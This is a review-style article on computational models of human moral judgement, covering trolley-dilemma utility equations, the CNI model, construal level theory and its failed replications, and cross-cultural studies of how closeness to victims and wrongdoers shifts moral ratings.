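# Cultural differences and psychological distance in computational models of human ethical reasoning

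## What the models compute, and what culture and distance mean in them

A computational model of moral judgement is a program or a set of equations that takes a description of a moral case and returns the judgement a person would probably make. Psychologists and computer scientists build such models to find out how people reach moral judgements, and some also hope to use them in machines whose decisions affect people. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) take inspiration from David Marr, who explained vision as a process that turns one kind of information into another, in terms exact enough for a programmer to use. Many theories in moral psychology predict only that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others. A computational model also has to give a number for how much more often.

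That number is hard to get right because people in different countries disagree about some cases, and the same person may judge a case differently when the person who suffers is a sister, a stranger or somebody not yet born. Researchers attribute the disagreement between countries to culture, and they describe the sister, the stranger and the unborn person as being at different psychological distances. Both terms can refer to several things, so a modeller has to choose one meaning for each before writing an equation.

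### A trolley case turned into numbers

The best-known test case goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another; five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Psychologists mostly use two later versions, which Gawronski and Ng (2024) describe in *Beyond Trolleyology*. In the switch dilemma, a trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, someone can save the five by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the lever and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

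The person at the lever is the decision-maker, and so is a participant in an experiment who reads the story and judges what ought to happen. The six people in danger are the patients, a term that here means anyone the act helps or harms.

To give such a story to a model, a researcher first rewrites it as a list of features. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, worked with answers from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. They wrote each outcome as a row of counts, such as two old men saved or three people crossing on a red light, multiplied every count by a weight and added up the results. The sum is the utility of the outcome, a single number for how good it is in the decision-maker's eyes. The weights are parameters: numbers that the researcher estimates from people's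 answers and that can differ between people or groups. If U is the utility of acting minus the utility of not acting, the model gives the probability that the person acts as

P(act) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Suppose each life saved has a weight of 0.5. Pulling the lever saves five people instead of one, so U is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and the probability of pulling is 0.88. The probability is also 0.88 in the footbridge case, because U counts only lives, but that prediction is badly wrong. The equation is missing something, perhaps a penalty for using force on a person, a rule against killing, or a simple reluctance to act. Subtracting one unit for reluctance would lower U to 1 and the probability to 0.73.

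An action bias is a general tendency to act or to do nothing, whoever is affected. The usual trolley cases cannot reveal it, because acting always saves more people and doing nothing always respects the rule against killing. Gawronski and Ng illustrate this with an altered footbridge case. A man is already about to fall in front of the trolley, his body would stop it, and the decision-maker could grab his arm. Grabbing him would follow the norm of care, but more people survive if the decision-maker does nothing. Someone who refuses both to push the man in the original case and to grab him in the altered one may simply prefer inaction.

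Their CNI model separates these motives by putting each dilemma to people in four versions, which vary whether the benefits of acting exceed the costs and whether a norm forbids the act or demands it. C is the probability that an answer follows the consequences. N is the probability that it follows the norm when consequences have not settled it, and I is the probability of choosing inaction when neither has. For a case built like the switch dilemma, this gives

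P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

When few people are willing to act, they may therefore have little concern for consequences, a strong attachment to the norm or a preference for inaction. Distinguishing these explanations takes all four versions of a dilemma, and even then some tendencies are measured less reliably than others. Among American online workers who took the test twice, a month apart, Gawronski and Ng report correlations of .81 for C and .84 for N but only .41 for I, so a single person's I score is unreliable.

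### What comes out, and how researchers check it

A model can aim to predict decisions about what to do, judgements of what others have done, or inferences about a person's character, three outputs that Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) distinguish in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*. In the decision task they describe, participants weigh money for themselves against painful electric shocks, which go either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. In the companion task, participants rate how blameworthy another person's choice was. Pain and profit mattered in both tasks, and blame rose with the extra shocks and fell with the extra money. A model that fits people's choices may not fit their ratings, since people sometimes condemn in others what they do themselves.

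The models can also predict response time. Kim and colleagues found that people took longer to decide when the model's predicted probability of swerving was near one half. They had fitted the model only to choices, so the match with response times is separate evidence for the model.

Fitting means adjusting a model's parameters until its predictions match the observed answers as closely as possible. A close fit proves little by itself, because an equation with enough parameters can match almost any set of answers. Researchers therefore leave some answers out of the fitting and test how well the model predicts them. Kim and colleagues fitted their model and three simpler ones to the first eight judgements that each respondent made, then used each model to predict the other five. It is harder to predict judgements about kinds of cases that have no close counterpart in the data. Awad and colleagues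 argue that matching patterns in past judgements will not be enough for such cases, and that the model needs something like the principles that people reason with.

All of this belongs to descriptive ethics, which studies the moral judgements people actually make, rather than normative ethics, which studies what is right. Even if 88 per cent of people would pull the lever, pulling it could still be wrong. Awad and colleagues give the example of a German commission on self-driving cars, which ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, although surveys showed that the public was mostly willing to spare the young over the old. A descriptive model of that public has to include age, even though a car that follows the commission has to ignore it. An accurate model will likewise reproduce any favouritism people show towards those who are near, but whether a machine should act on that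 favouritism is a normative question.

### Distance to whom, or to what

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, measure psychological distance from a fixed point, the self in the here and now. Something can be distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. An event next year is more distant than one tomorrow, a stranger is more distant than a brother, and an unlikely accident is more distant than one that has happened.

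The central claim of their construal level theory is that, on all four dimensions, people think more abstractly about things that are more distant. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year before, a guest thinks of well-dressed people and of celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony. The claim fared poorly in the paper's own large replication.

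This is a claim about how people think, and it does not by itself imply that they care less about distant people. In a trolley case, abstract thinking might make people focus on the number of lives or on the principle that one should not kill. A modeller who makes distant people count for less is adding a separate assumption about welfare weight, which is how much one person's good counts in another's decision.

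There is some reason to be careful with that assumption. Yu and colleagues describe participants' choices about money and shocks with the equation

V(harm) = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where V is the value of the more harmful option, Δm is the extra money it brings, Δs is the extra shocks, and κ measures aversion to harm. The model that fitted best had one κ for shocks to oneself and another for shocks to the stranger. Nobody is socially closer than oneself, yet κ was on average higher for the stranger: people wanted more money to hurt someone else than to be hurt. Nor is κ purely a welfare weight. It is an exchange rate between money and pain, and it would rise if the stranger's pain mattered more or if money earned by hurting a stranger were worth less. Brain scans favoured the explanation about money, according to Yu and colleagues. The choices alone could not have decided it.

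Studies of distance also differ in which distance they vary. An experimenter can change the distance to the patient by putting the decision-maker's own child on the side track. (Frank Chapman Sharp gave Wisconsin undergraduates a problem of this kind in 1905, about a railway switchman whose own child was the one to be sacrificed.) Another experimenter might change the distance to the person being judged, by asking participants to judge a man who has already pulled the lever and telling them that he is their brother or that he is a stranger. The distance to the patients stays the same. A third might keep every relationship the same and change the distance to the event, by setting the accident tomorrow or in thirty years.

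These distances need not shift judgement in the same direction. Closeness to the victim could well make people harsher, and closeness to the wrongdoer more lenient. If an experimenter moves a whole story to another continent, the victim, wrongdoer and event all move together, and the result will not show which of them mattered. Even the two standard trolley cases differ in distance, since in the footbridge case the decision-maker is within arm's reach of the man who dies. Modellers therefore cannot assume that a parameter estimated from one kind of study will hold for another.

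### What stands in for culture

In most of this research, culture means country. Some researchers use the language of the test instead, and a few measure people's values with a questionnaire. In Kim and colleagues' model, a group can be a country, a culture or a region with shared customs. They can infer a respondent's country from the approximate location in the Moral Machine data.

Location is easy to record but is only a limited indicator of a person's upbringing. Gawronski and Ng describe their own backgrounds in a note. Gawronski grew up in a Western European culture and trained in Germany and the United States. Ng grew up in a Southeast Asian culture and trained in Singapore, Britain and the United States. Both work at the University of Texas at Austin, so a website that sorted visitors by location would count them as American.

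Calderon and colleagues recruited 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions, an unusually wide spread for psychology. Their average age was 21.6 years, 69 per cent were women, and 52 of the participating laboratories gave course credit. The United States contributed 2,559 people and the Philippines 44. With samples like these, researchers are comparing students across countries rather than whole populations, and 44 people are a weak basis for any statement about Filipino culture.

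Countries also differ in wealth, law, religion and road habits, so a gap between two national averages does not show which of these is responsible. And a national average hides disagreement among people in the same country.

### Three places where culture or distance can enter

Culture and psychological distance can each enter a model as a feature of the case, a parameter of the judge, or a change in the model's structure. The invented examples in the table all use the switch dilemma.

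| Place of entry | Distance | Culture |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of the case | The description records that the person on the side track is the decision-maker's cousin | The description records that local custom forbids the act |
| Parameter of the judge | One person's concern drops steeply from kin to strangers, another's hardly at all | People in one country give more weight, on average, to the norm against killing |
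| Structure of the model | People add up lives among strangers but follow a fixed rule for kin | Most people in one country trade lives against each other, while many in another refuse to |

A feature is the simplest thing to add to a model. A feature for whether someone is a cousin, for example, takes one column in the description and has one weight in the sum. If everyone shares that weight, the model predicts the same favouritism towards cousins in every country.

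Models that treat culture as a parameter use the same equations for every group and let the parameter values vary. Gawronski and Ng explicitly assume that the same three factors shape moral judgement everywhere and that only their strength differs. To compare two groups, a researcher forces a parameter such as N to be equal in both and checks whether the model fits significantly worse. If it does, the groups differ on N. The comparison is valid only if the equations suit both groups, so a poor overall fit in one group would make that group's value of N hard to interpret.

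Estimating parameters for individuals runs into a shortage of data. A Moral Machine session yields thirteen judgements, and Kim and colleagues' model has eighteen weights per person. Thirteen either-or answers cannot pin down eighteen numbers. Their solution is a hierarchical model, in which each person's weights come from a distribution for the person's group:

w_i ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g)

Here w_i is the set of weights for person i, and w^g is the group's average weights. Σ^g describes how much members differ on each weight and which weights tend to go together. When someone's own answers reveal little, the estimate of their weights stays close to the group's average, and it moves away as answers accumulate. A person who puts a high value on infants probably also puts a high value on pregnant women, so evidence about one weight also informs the estimate of the other. A further layer can link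 the groups in the same way, with each group's averages drawn from a wider distribution. Culture in such a model is an average with a spread around it, which is fairer to the people of a country than a single national number. Using countries as the groups still assumes that they are the right groups to use.

Changing an equation's structure is more radical than changing its weights. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compares 526 utility functions, which differ in which of 17 settings are switched on. One setting adds exponents, so that an extra unit can be worth less to someone who already has a lot; another gives gains and losses separate parameters. Two people with different settings follow different rules, and adjusting the weights in a single equation may not capture the difference. Sacred values, which people refuse to trade against ordinary goods, are an obvious candidate for a change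 of structure. Somebody who will not push the man to save five people may not push him to save five thousand either. A weighted sum can imitate this refusal by putting a very large penalty on pushing, but a large enough number of lives will still outweigh the penalty.

A model's structure and its features are not always clearly separate. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) compares a "Utilitarian" model, which adds up the value of the characters on each side of the road, with a "Hybrid" model, which brings in a second kind of moral thinking by adding features that stand for moral rules.

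These options can be impossible to tell apart on a single case, because each can produce the same percentage of people pulling the lever. Suppose people in one country pull it less often than people in another. Those in the first country may picture the man on the side track as a neighbour while the others picture a stranger, they may have a stronger bias towards inaction, or many of them may refuse to trade lives at all. Further cases are needed to separate these explanations. If the story states that the man is a stranger, a difference that came from picturing a neighbour should shrink. If doing nothing becomes the choice that saves more people, a bias towards inaction will favour saving them. If five lives become five hundred, only the people who refuse to trade lives will respond exactly as before.

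## Experiments that vary how near the victim is

Anyone who builds psychological distance into a model has to know in which direction it changes moral judgement, but the two best-known sets of experiments found opposite effects. The two sets also differ in what they vary. Few studies bring only the victim nearer. Most change how distant the whole event is in time or space, and some change whose point of view the participant takes.

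### Harsher from afar, or harsher up close

In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) predicted that people condemn a wrong more strongly when it is distant. They reasoned from construal level theory that distance makes people think more abstractly, which draws attention to moral principles and away from details that might excuse the act. In one example, a brother and sister sleep together and use contraception. Someone who pictures this up close notices the contraception as well as the incest, and may judge the pair less severely than someone who pictures it from far off.

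*Construal Level Theory and Moral Judgments* (Mårtensson, 2017) describes four studies that supported the prediction. In one, participants more often described a wrong in terms of the principle it broke when they imagined it in the distant future. In another, they judged wrongs set next year more harshly than the same wrongs set tomorrow. A third study varied social distance by asking participants to judge either by their own thoughts and feelings or by another person's, and they judged more harshly when using the other person's. In the last, participants gave more praise to good deeds, such as adopting a child, when the deeds were set further in the future.

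None of these experiments moves a victim closer to the decision-maker. Some of the stories hardly have a victim, such as one in which a man eats his own dead dog. The result for social distance also has another possible explanation, because participants asked how another person would feel about incest may just report what they believe most people think.

Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, set out to build on these findings and got the opposite result. They varied how abstractly people were thinking instead of varying distance. In their first study, 34 students at Northwestern University began with the phrase "improve and maintain health". Half wrote why they would do that, then why they wanted the thing they had just named, and so on toward more abstract goals. The other half wrote how they would do it, in smaller and smaller steps. Everyone then rated four wrongs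 that Eyal and colleagues had also used, including the incest and the dog, on a scale from −5 to 5. The "how" group was harsher, with an average severity of 3.67 against 2.55 for the "why" group. The gap was about one standard deviation, which is very large for a warm-up exercise unrelated to the wrongs being judged.

The pattern held in three more experiments. Forty-six students judged wrongs from college life, such as leaving a friend in danger of alcohol poisoning, and the "how" group again judged more severely. The "why" group used more abstract language when recalling the stories, so the exercise had worked as intended. Thirty-two students judged good deeds, and the "how" group gave more praise (4.75 against 4.03 on a six-point scale). For the fourth experiment, Gong and Medin replaced the health exercise with one about categories of animals and found the same result with 42 students.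 Concrete thinking seems to make people's judgments more extreme in both directions, an effect Eyal and colleagues had attributed to distance.

The two teams then tried each other's experiments. Gong and Medin repeated the tomorrow-or-next-year study with the materials translated from Hebrew into English and still found the reverse of the original result. Tal Eyal ran two of Gong and Medin's experiments in Israel, where the answers differed in the same direction as in Gong and Medin's results, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

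In *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, Žeželj and Jokić (2014), who belonged to neither team, ran four larger studies and found partial support for each side. Distance in time had no systematic effect. Social distance made judgement harsher, as Eyal and colleagues had found, and abstract thinking made it milder, as Gong and Medin had found. These last two results are awkward for the theory, because if social distance worked by making people think abstractly, both should shift judgement in the same direction. They shift it in opposite directions, so something else about taking another person's viewpoint must be responsible for the effect of social distance.

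### Why distance could push both ways

Two plausible accounts make opposite predictions about how distance affects moral condemnation. On the abstraction account, distance leads people to disregard the circumstances and focus on the principle, so they condemn a distant act more. On the other account, people feel more concern for a suffering person who is close to them, which makes whoever caused the suffering look worse, so they condemn a distant act less.

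Both could be true at once. Write the severity of a judgement at distance d as

S(d) = P(d) + C(d)

where P is the part that comes from applying a principle and C the part that comes from concern for the victim. Suppose that between a near and a far version of a story P rises from 2 to 3 while C falls from 3 to 2. Severity is 5 in both versions, and an experimenter who records only severity will report that distance does nothing. With slightly different numbers the same two processes would give Eyal and colleagues' result, or the reverse. A single rating scale cannot identify P and C separately.

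Sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, complicate matters further because even the abstraction account gives two opposing predictions for them. Yavuz, Küntay and Brouwer (2023), in *The effect of foreign language and psychological distance on moral judgment*, find both in the literature. Some researchers argue that abstract thinkers attend to ends rather than means, so distance should make them more willing to sacrifice one person for five. Others argue that abstract thinkers hold to the rule against killing, so distance should make them less willing. The two sides disagree about which principle people apply when they think abstractly. Mårtensson reports a 2014 study by Rixom and Mishra in which abstract-minded people followed a principle other than honesty: they were more willing to lie when lying would bring in more money for charity.

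Concern doesn't lead to a single prediction either, because the prediction depends on whom the decision-maker feels close to. Someone who feels close to the man on the side track will be reluctant to pull the lever, while someone who feels close to the five people will be keen to pull it.

Distance may also change which facts people weigh without changing the overall severity of their judgements. *Observers' motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors' intent* (Staples and Plaks, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which participants judged a killing. Participants could consider the killer's aim, meaning whether he or she had the death in mind at that moment, and the killer's physical control over the fatal act. They put more emphasis on the aim when the killing had happened 75 years ago rather than two weeks ago. A model would need an interaction to represent this, with distance changing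 the weight of another feature, because a term that only adds or subtracts severity would not capture the effect.

### Does distance make people think abstractly at all?

According to the abstraction account, distance makes thinking more abstract, and abstract thinking changes the judgement. Calderon and colleagues tested the first claim in their international replication. Participants read a list of everyday actions and chose either a concrete or an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the options were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of abstract choices.

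Each of the four kinds of distance had its own experiment, with just over 2,900 people. The table gives the effects as d, the difference between the far and near groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive d means that distance made people think more abstractly, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near version | Far version | d in the original study | d in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
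| Time | Doing the actions tomorrow | Doing them next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home just outside one's own city | A new home outside a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social relation | A person of similar age, same gender and shared interests does them | A person who differs in all of these does them | none to repeat | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% chance of moving | Helping a friend who has a 5% chance of moving | none to repeat | 0.03 |

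The original studies had 32 participants for time and 68 for space. In the replication, moving the actions from tomorrow to next year added, on average, about a third of one abstract choice out of nineteen. The reversed effect for social relation came from the questionnaire's wording. Its abstract descriptions mostly sound nicer than its concrete ones, and people chose nicer descriptions for somebody like themselves. When Calderon and colleagues accounted for this, the effect fell to 0.006. Participants did notice the distances, since in a separate check they rated the far versions as much farther away than the near ones, with effects between 0.98 and 1.98.

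Distance has only a small effect on abstraction, which limits how much it can change moral judgement by that route. Even on the generous assumption that one standard deviation of extra abstraction makes a judgement one standard deviation harsher, moving a wrong from tomorrow to next year would make the judgement only 0.08 standard deviations harsher. If abstraction affects judgement half as strongly, the figure is 0.04, and Calderon and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of about that size takes more than 18,000 participants. Most experiments on distance and morality have had well under a hundredth of that number.

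Defenders of the theory dispute the replication. The commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the test language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the manipulations of distance were weak or confusing. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that do show an effect of time. The complaint about attention has some merit, since 17 per cent of participants failed a question about the instructions they had just read, but excluding them left the estimate for time at 0.08. The choice of questionnaire is a more serious limitation, because it covers only the contrast between why and how people do things, which is just one part of the theory's account of abstraction.

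Other evidence supports the replication's result, however. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already failed twice to find that unlikely events make people think more abstractly, using 115 and 120 participants where the originals had 20 and 34. A 2025 conference talk, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, described repeats of 20 randomly chosen published studies on the theory, with 6,513 participants in all, of which 19 failed. Calderon and colleagues also report that Maier and colleagues reanalysed the field's main meta-analysis in 2024 and found that the average effect of distance on abstraction was near zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

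All this should lower confidence in older summaries of the moral studies. Of the 24 articles that Mårtensson reviewed, 13 found stronger moral judgement or more moral behaviour with distance or abstraction, and only two found the opposite. A count like that is only as good as the studies in it, and it can mislead when journals turn down null results. The thirteen are not independent of each other either, since Jens Agerström is an author of six. (He is also among the many authors of the replication that went against the theory.)

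Most of this criticism does not apply to Gong and Medin's findings, because they changed abstraction directly instead of using distance to produce it. However, their samples were small and consisted of students at one American university.

### Sacrificial dilemmas told near and far

In *Up Close & Personal* (2022), Brustman and Horton introduced distance into sacrificial dilemmas by rewriting the text. They used four dilemmas in which killing one person would save others: throwing someone off an overloaded lifeboat, smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers will not hear it, killing a wounded soldier so that the rest can escape, and giving up one child to keep both from dying. They left out the trolley problem because too many people know it.

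Each dilemma came in three versions. The original addresses the reader as "you". In the near version of the lifeboat story, a narrator who says "I" boards a cruise ship a couple of days from now, smoke breaks out on deck, and the passenger who might go overboard is soaked and bleeding badly. In the far version, "someone" is on a ship in distant waters ten years from now, and the story barely describes the injured person. The researchers also told readers of the near versions to imagine having the experiences themselves and readers of the far versions to imagine watching someone else.

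After exclusions there were 311 participants, all living in the United States, with about a hundred reading each version. They rated the killing from 0 (completely inappropriate) to 6 (completely appropriate). The averages were 2.59 for the near versions, 3.12 for the far ones and 3.23 for the originals. The near versions differed reliably from both of the others, but the far versions did not differ reliably from the originals. Brustman and Horton suggest that the standard dilemmas, with their faceless victims and missing details, may already be about as distant as a story can get. If they are right, a model fitted to answers to ordinary trolley problems describes moral judgement about psychologically distant victims, and it will overestimate how appropriate people find the killing in a more vivid case.

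The experiment cannot show which change mattered, because time, place, narrator, likelihood and vividness all changed together. The change in likelihood probably worked against the result. In the near version the boat "will" stay afloat if the passenger goes overboard, while in the far version it only "would", and a surer benefit ought to make the killing look more acceptable. The change of narrator is a bigger problem, because a reader who rejects the near killing may feel more for the bleeding passenger or may dislike the thought of doing it herself, and only the first reaction is about distance to the victim. The preprint has also not been peer reviewed.

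An exploratory comparison in the same data suggests that distance may have affected Republicans and Democrats differently. The two groups gave almost identical average ratings to the near versions (2.56 and 2.55) and to the originals (3.32 and 3.31), but for the far versions the Republicans' average was 2.47 and the Democrats' was 3.39. Only 68 participants were Republicans, spread over three conditions, and the difference in the effect of distance was not statistically significant (p around .10). The comparison needs repeating with many more people before anyone builds this difference into a model.

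### A foreign language as a kind of distance

Reading a dilemma in a foreign language can also detach people from it, even when the story stays the same. In 2014 Costa and colleagues reported that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the case in a foreign language, but no more willing to pull the lever in the switch case. Psychologists call this the foreign language effect. One explanation is that people feel less emotion in a language they learned in a classroom. Another is that moral rules, which people learn as children in their native language, come to mind less easily in a later one. Some later studies found the effect in speakers of Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Dutch and other languages, but several others did not find it.

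This effect can complicate comparisons between cultures. If students in Istanbul answer in English and students in Madrid answer in Spanish, a difference between their answers could come from the language of the test rather than from Turkish or Spanish morality.

Yavuz and colleagues tested for the effect in Turkey by randomly assigning 203 native Turkish speakers to read the switch and footbridge cases in Turkish or English. Language made no significant difference. Answers to the footbridge case leaned in the expected direction, but in a Bayesian analysis, the data were about four times more likely if language had no effect than if it had one. Most participants were students at Koç University who used English regularly, and the researchers think their fluency may have removed the emotional gap between the languages. Language also had no detectable effect in a second experiment, in which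 467 people responded to nine everyday scenarios where someone could follow a norm or serve their own interest.

Both experiments tested distance more weakly than language, because the researchers measured it instead of varying it. They asked participants how likely such an event was to happen in their own lives, and treated a likelier event as a closer one. In the everyday scenarios, each extra point on the five-point likelihood scale multiplied the odds of a self-interested answer by about 1.16. Yavuz and colleagues read this as support for construal level theory, which holds that nearness should draw attention away from principles and towards circumstances. But the causation could easily run the other way, since a person who would cheat in an exam may find the situation familiar for that reason. In the first experiment, higher likelihood ratings were associated with more willingness to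 sacrifice, but only among those reading in English, a result nobody had predicted.

The researchers varied only one kind of distance, the age of the person facing the choice. Participants, who were all adults, rated children as least similar to themselves in age, and they chose the self-interested answer more often for a child than for an adult. This goes against the theory, though the reason may be that adults excuse children. The stories gave no ages for the people affected by the choice.

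### What comes along with distance

Many of these difficulties arise because other factors usually change along with distance. In *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) examine whether distance itself makes people feel less obliged to help a stranger.

In five experiments, Nagel and Waldmann separated distance from the factors that usually accompany it, and found that distance by itself did not change how strongly people thought that someone ought to help. If a woman sees a man collapse in her own street, she can see what is wrong and reach him in seconds, and he is probably a fellow citizen. If he collapses on another continent, she learns of it from the news and can only send money that may not arrive, and he is probably a foreigner. She may well feel less obliged to help him, but this could be because she knows of the need less directly,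 because her help would be less effective or because they do not belong to the same group, rather than because he is far away.

In a model's terms, the felt obligation to help might be

O = a·distance + b·shared group + c·effectiveness + e·directness

If every distant victim in the data is also a foreigner whom it is hard to help, many combinations of a, b, c and e fit equally well, and a researcher who includes only distance will attribute the whole effect to a. Nagel and Waldmann's result suggests that a is close to zero. The distance-only model would therefore go wrong in new cases, predicting little concern for a compatriot stranded abroad and a great deal for a foreign tourist next door.

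Researchers have found it hard to vary physical distance without changing something else. In one experiment that Staples and Plaks describe, a killing took place either in Canada, where the participants lived, or in Russia, so nationality changed along with location. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2022) were more careful in *The effects of psychological distance on spontaneous justice inferences*. They told Chinese students only that some events had happened about 5 or about 5,000 kilometres away, without naming the places, but the students still felt more familiar with the nearer place.

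In that experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured reaction times rather than moral ratings. Students read sentences, such as one about a person who gets the same scores as others but no praise, and then quickly said whether a word like "unfair" had appeared. Readers who have already thought "unfair" are slower to say no. This delay averaged 124 milliseconds for distant events and 40 for near ones, and the difference remained after adjusting for familiarity. Distance may therefore make people quicker to see injustice in an event. But the estimate is rough, with only 68 students, and modellers cannot use these delays to determine how severely a reader would judge the event or how much the victim's welfare counts.

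### What a modeller can take as settled

It is safer to give a model separate inputs for the patient's relation to the decision-maker, the wrongdoer's relation to the person judging, the time, the place and the likelihood than to combine them into one distance variable. Construal level theory would allow a single scale, because it holds that every kind of distance acts through abstraction, but the evidence for this shared mechanism is now very weak. In Žeželj and Jokić's studies, social distance changed moral judgement but distance in time did not.

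A model can start with a weight of zero on physical distance if it has other inputs for group membership and for how much good the help would do. The weight on time should also be near zero because replications disagree about the direction of its effect, though the evidence for this is weaker than for physical distance. The model also needs a separate input for how concretely the case is described. Otherwise, differences in wording between two studies of the same dilemma may look like differences in moral judgment. Up-close wording lowered approval of killing in Brustman and Horton's dilemmas, and thinking about "how" made students judge more harshly in Gong and Medin's.

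These experiments do not establish that people give less weight to a victim's welfare as distance grows. Blaming a distant wrong more harshly does not mean valuing the distant victim more, and readers' refusal to throw a bleeding passenger overboard may have little to do with how much they value that passenger's life. A more direct test would keep the wording, narrator and date fixed and separately vary whether the person on the side track is a friend or a stranger and whether the five on the main track are friends or strangers. If people care more about those who are close, fewer should pull the lever when the one is a friend, and more should pull it when the five are friends. If closeness only makes people think more concretely, it should matter much less which track the friends are on.

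## Whether nearness matters equally in every country

In the trolley problem, putting a friend on the side track may stop most people in one country from pulling the lever but make little difference in another. Or friendship may have the same effect everywhere, with countries differing only in how willing people are to pull the lever at all. The second possibility is easier to model, because researchers can add one number for the country to one for distance. The first requires an interaction term, which lets the effect of distance vary by country. If the effect doesn't vary, researchers can measure it in students in Illinois and use it in a model of moral judgement in Indonesia.

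### Relatives and strangers in six countries

In *Does it matter who harmed whom?*, McKee, Kim and colleagues (2023) asked 6,354 people in Brazil, China, Korea, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States to judge short scenes of cruelty. About half the participants read only about physical harm, such as a woman pouring hot coffee on a man for insulting her. The rest read only about emotional harm, such as a woman making fun of a man because his girlfriend had dumped him. Everyone read four scenes, one for each combination of wrongdoer (relative or stranger) and victim (relative or stranger).

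After each scene, participants rated how wrong the act was from 1 to 100. They also picked one of five pictures to show how close they were to the wrongdoer, and did the same for the victim. The researchers subtracted the victim's closeness score from the wrongdoer's and called the result distance. It runs from −4, much closer to the victim, to +4, much closer to the wrongdoer. The subtraction loses some information, since a quarrel between two brothers the participant loves and a quarrel between two strangers both score 0.

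The model that McKee and colleagues chose has the form

wrongness = a(country) + b(pairing) + s(pairing) × D

where D is the distance score and s is the number of points by which the rating changes for each step of D. Their coefficients give these values for Brazil:

| Who harms whom | Emotional harm: rating at D = 0 | Emotional harm: change per step of D | Physical harm: rating at D = 0 | Physical harm: change per step of D |
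|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative harms relative | 83.8 | −3.7 | 91.6 | −1.9 |
| Relative harms stranger | 87.3 | −0.2 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Stranger harms relative | 86.8 | −1.8 | 95.5 | −1.2 |
| Stranger harms stranger | 81.9 | −3.7 | 89.3 | −2.7 |

For each of the other countries, the model subtracts a fixed amount from every rating. For emotional harm, the amount is 3.2 points in Romania, 4.9 in Korea, 10.2 in the United Kingdom, 15.4 in China and 15.5 in the United States. For physical harm, it is 2.1 in Romania, 3.5 in Korea, 4.0 in the United Kingdom, 7.5 in the United States and 15.9 in China.

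If a Brazilian feels three steps closer to her cousin than to a stranger, the model predicts that she will give a rating of about 92 when the stranger humiliates the cousin and about 87 when the cousin humiliates the stranger. She favours her cousin by only five points out of 100.

McKee and colleagues predicted that people would judge insiders' wrongs less harshly than outsiders' and harm to insiders more harshly than harm to outsiders. They report robust support for both predictions, but the coefficients are more mixed. At D = 0, when the victim was a relative, participants judged a stranger more harshly than a relative, by 2.9 points for emotional harm and 3.9 for physical harm. When the victim was a stranger, they judged the relative more harshly, by 5.3 and 2.3 points. Psychologists call this second pattern the black sheep effect, in which people condemn members of their own group more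 strongly for breaking its norms. A model that always excuses relatives would wrongly predict people's judgments when the victim is a stranger.

Distance mattered less for physical harm. McKee and colleagues suggest this is because physical harm is easier to see and harder to dismiss. The rating scale may also be responsible, since it ends at 100 and a rating of 92 has little room to rise. For a Brazilian who feels four steps closer to a relative attacked by a stranger, the model predicts a rating of 100.4.

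Whether distance matters more in some of the six countries than in others remains open. McKee and colleagues built their model by adding one term at a time: pairing, distance, country, the interaction of pairing with distance, and finally political ideology, which they dropped because it did not improve the model. They did not add an interaction of country with either distance or pairing, so the chosen model has the same slopes for all six countries. If the true slope for distance were −6 in Korea and −1 in Britain, the model's single estimate would fall somewhere in between. McKee and colleagues write that the insider effects appeared consistently across all countries, but this model cannot show that. Their data and code are public, so other researchers could add the missing terms.

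The same gap affects their conclusion about collectivism, the tendency to put the group before the individual. They expected people in collectivist countries to distinguish more sharply between insiders and outsiders, but they compared each country's average severity. They found no support for an effect of collectivism because China resembled the United States more than it resembled Korea. Collectivism could increase the difference between relatives and strangers without making anyone harsher overall, so their expectation is still untested. Even the differences in average severity are hard to attribute to culture, since the Brazilian sample was 78 per cent women and had an average age of 23, compared with 37 in Korea and Britain.

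### What people give up for number twenty on the list

Research on generosity has tested more directly whether distance matters equally everywhere. In 2006 Jones and Rachlin asked American students to imagine a list of the hundred people closest to them, in order of closeness. The students then chose between money for themselves and money for the person at a given rank. They gave up less for people further down the list, a pattern called social discounting. The amount fits the curve

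v(N) = V / (1 + kN)

where v is what a benefit to the person at rank N is worth to the chooser, V sets the height of the curve and k sets how quickly it falls. With V at €80 and k at 0.07, the person at rank 5 is worth a sacrifice of 80 / 1.35, or about €59, and the person at rank 50 a sacrifice of 80 / 4.5, or about €18. The curve is steep at first and then flattens. Between ranks 1 and 5 the value falls by more than €15, but between ranks 50 and 54 it falls by only about €1.

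A modeller could use this curve to set each patient's welfare weight. But the choices measure generosity rather than moral judgement, since someone may believe she owes a stranger as much as a friend and still keep the money.

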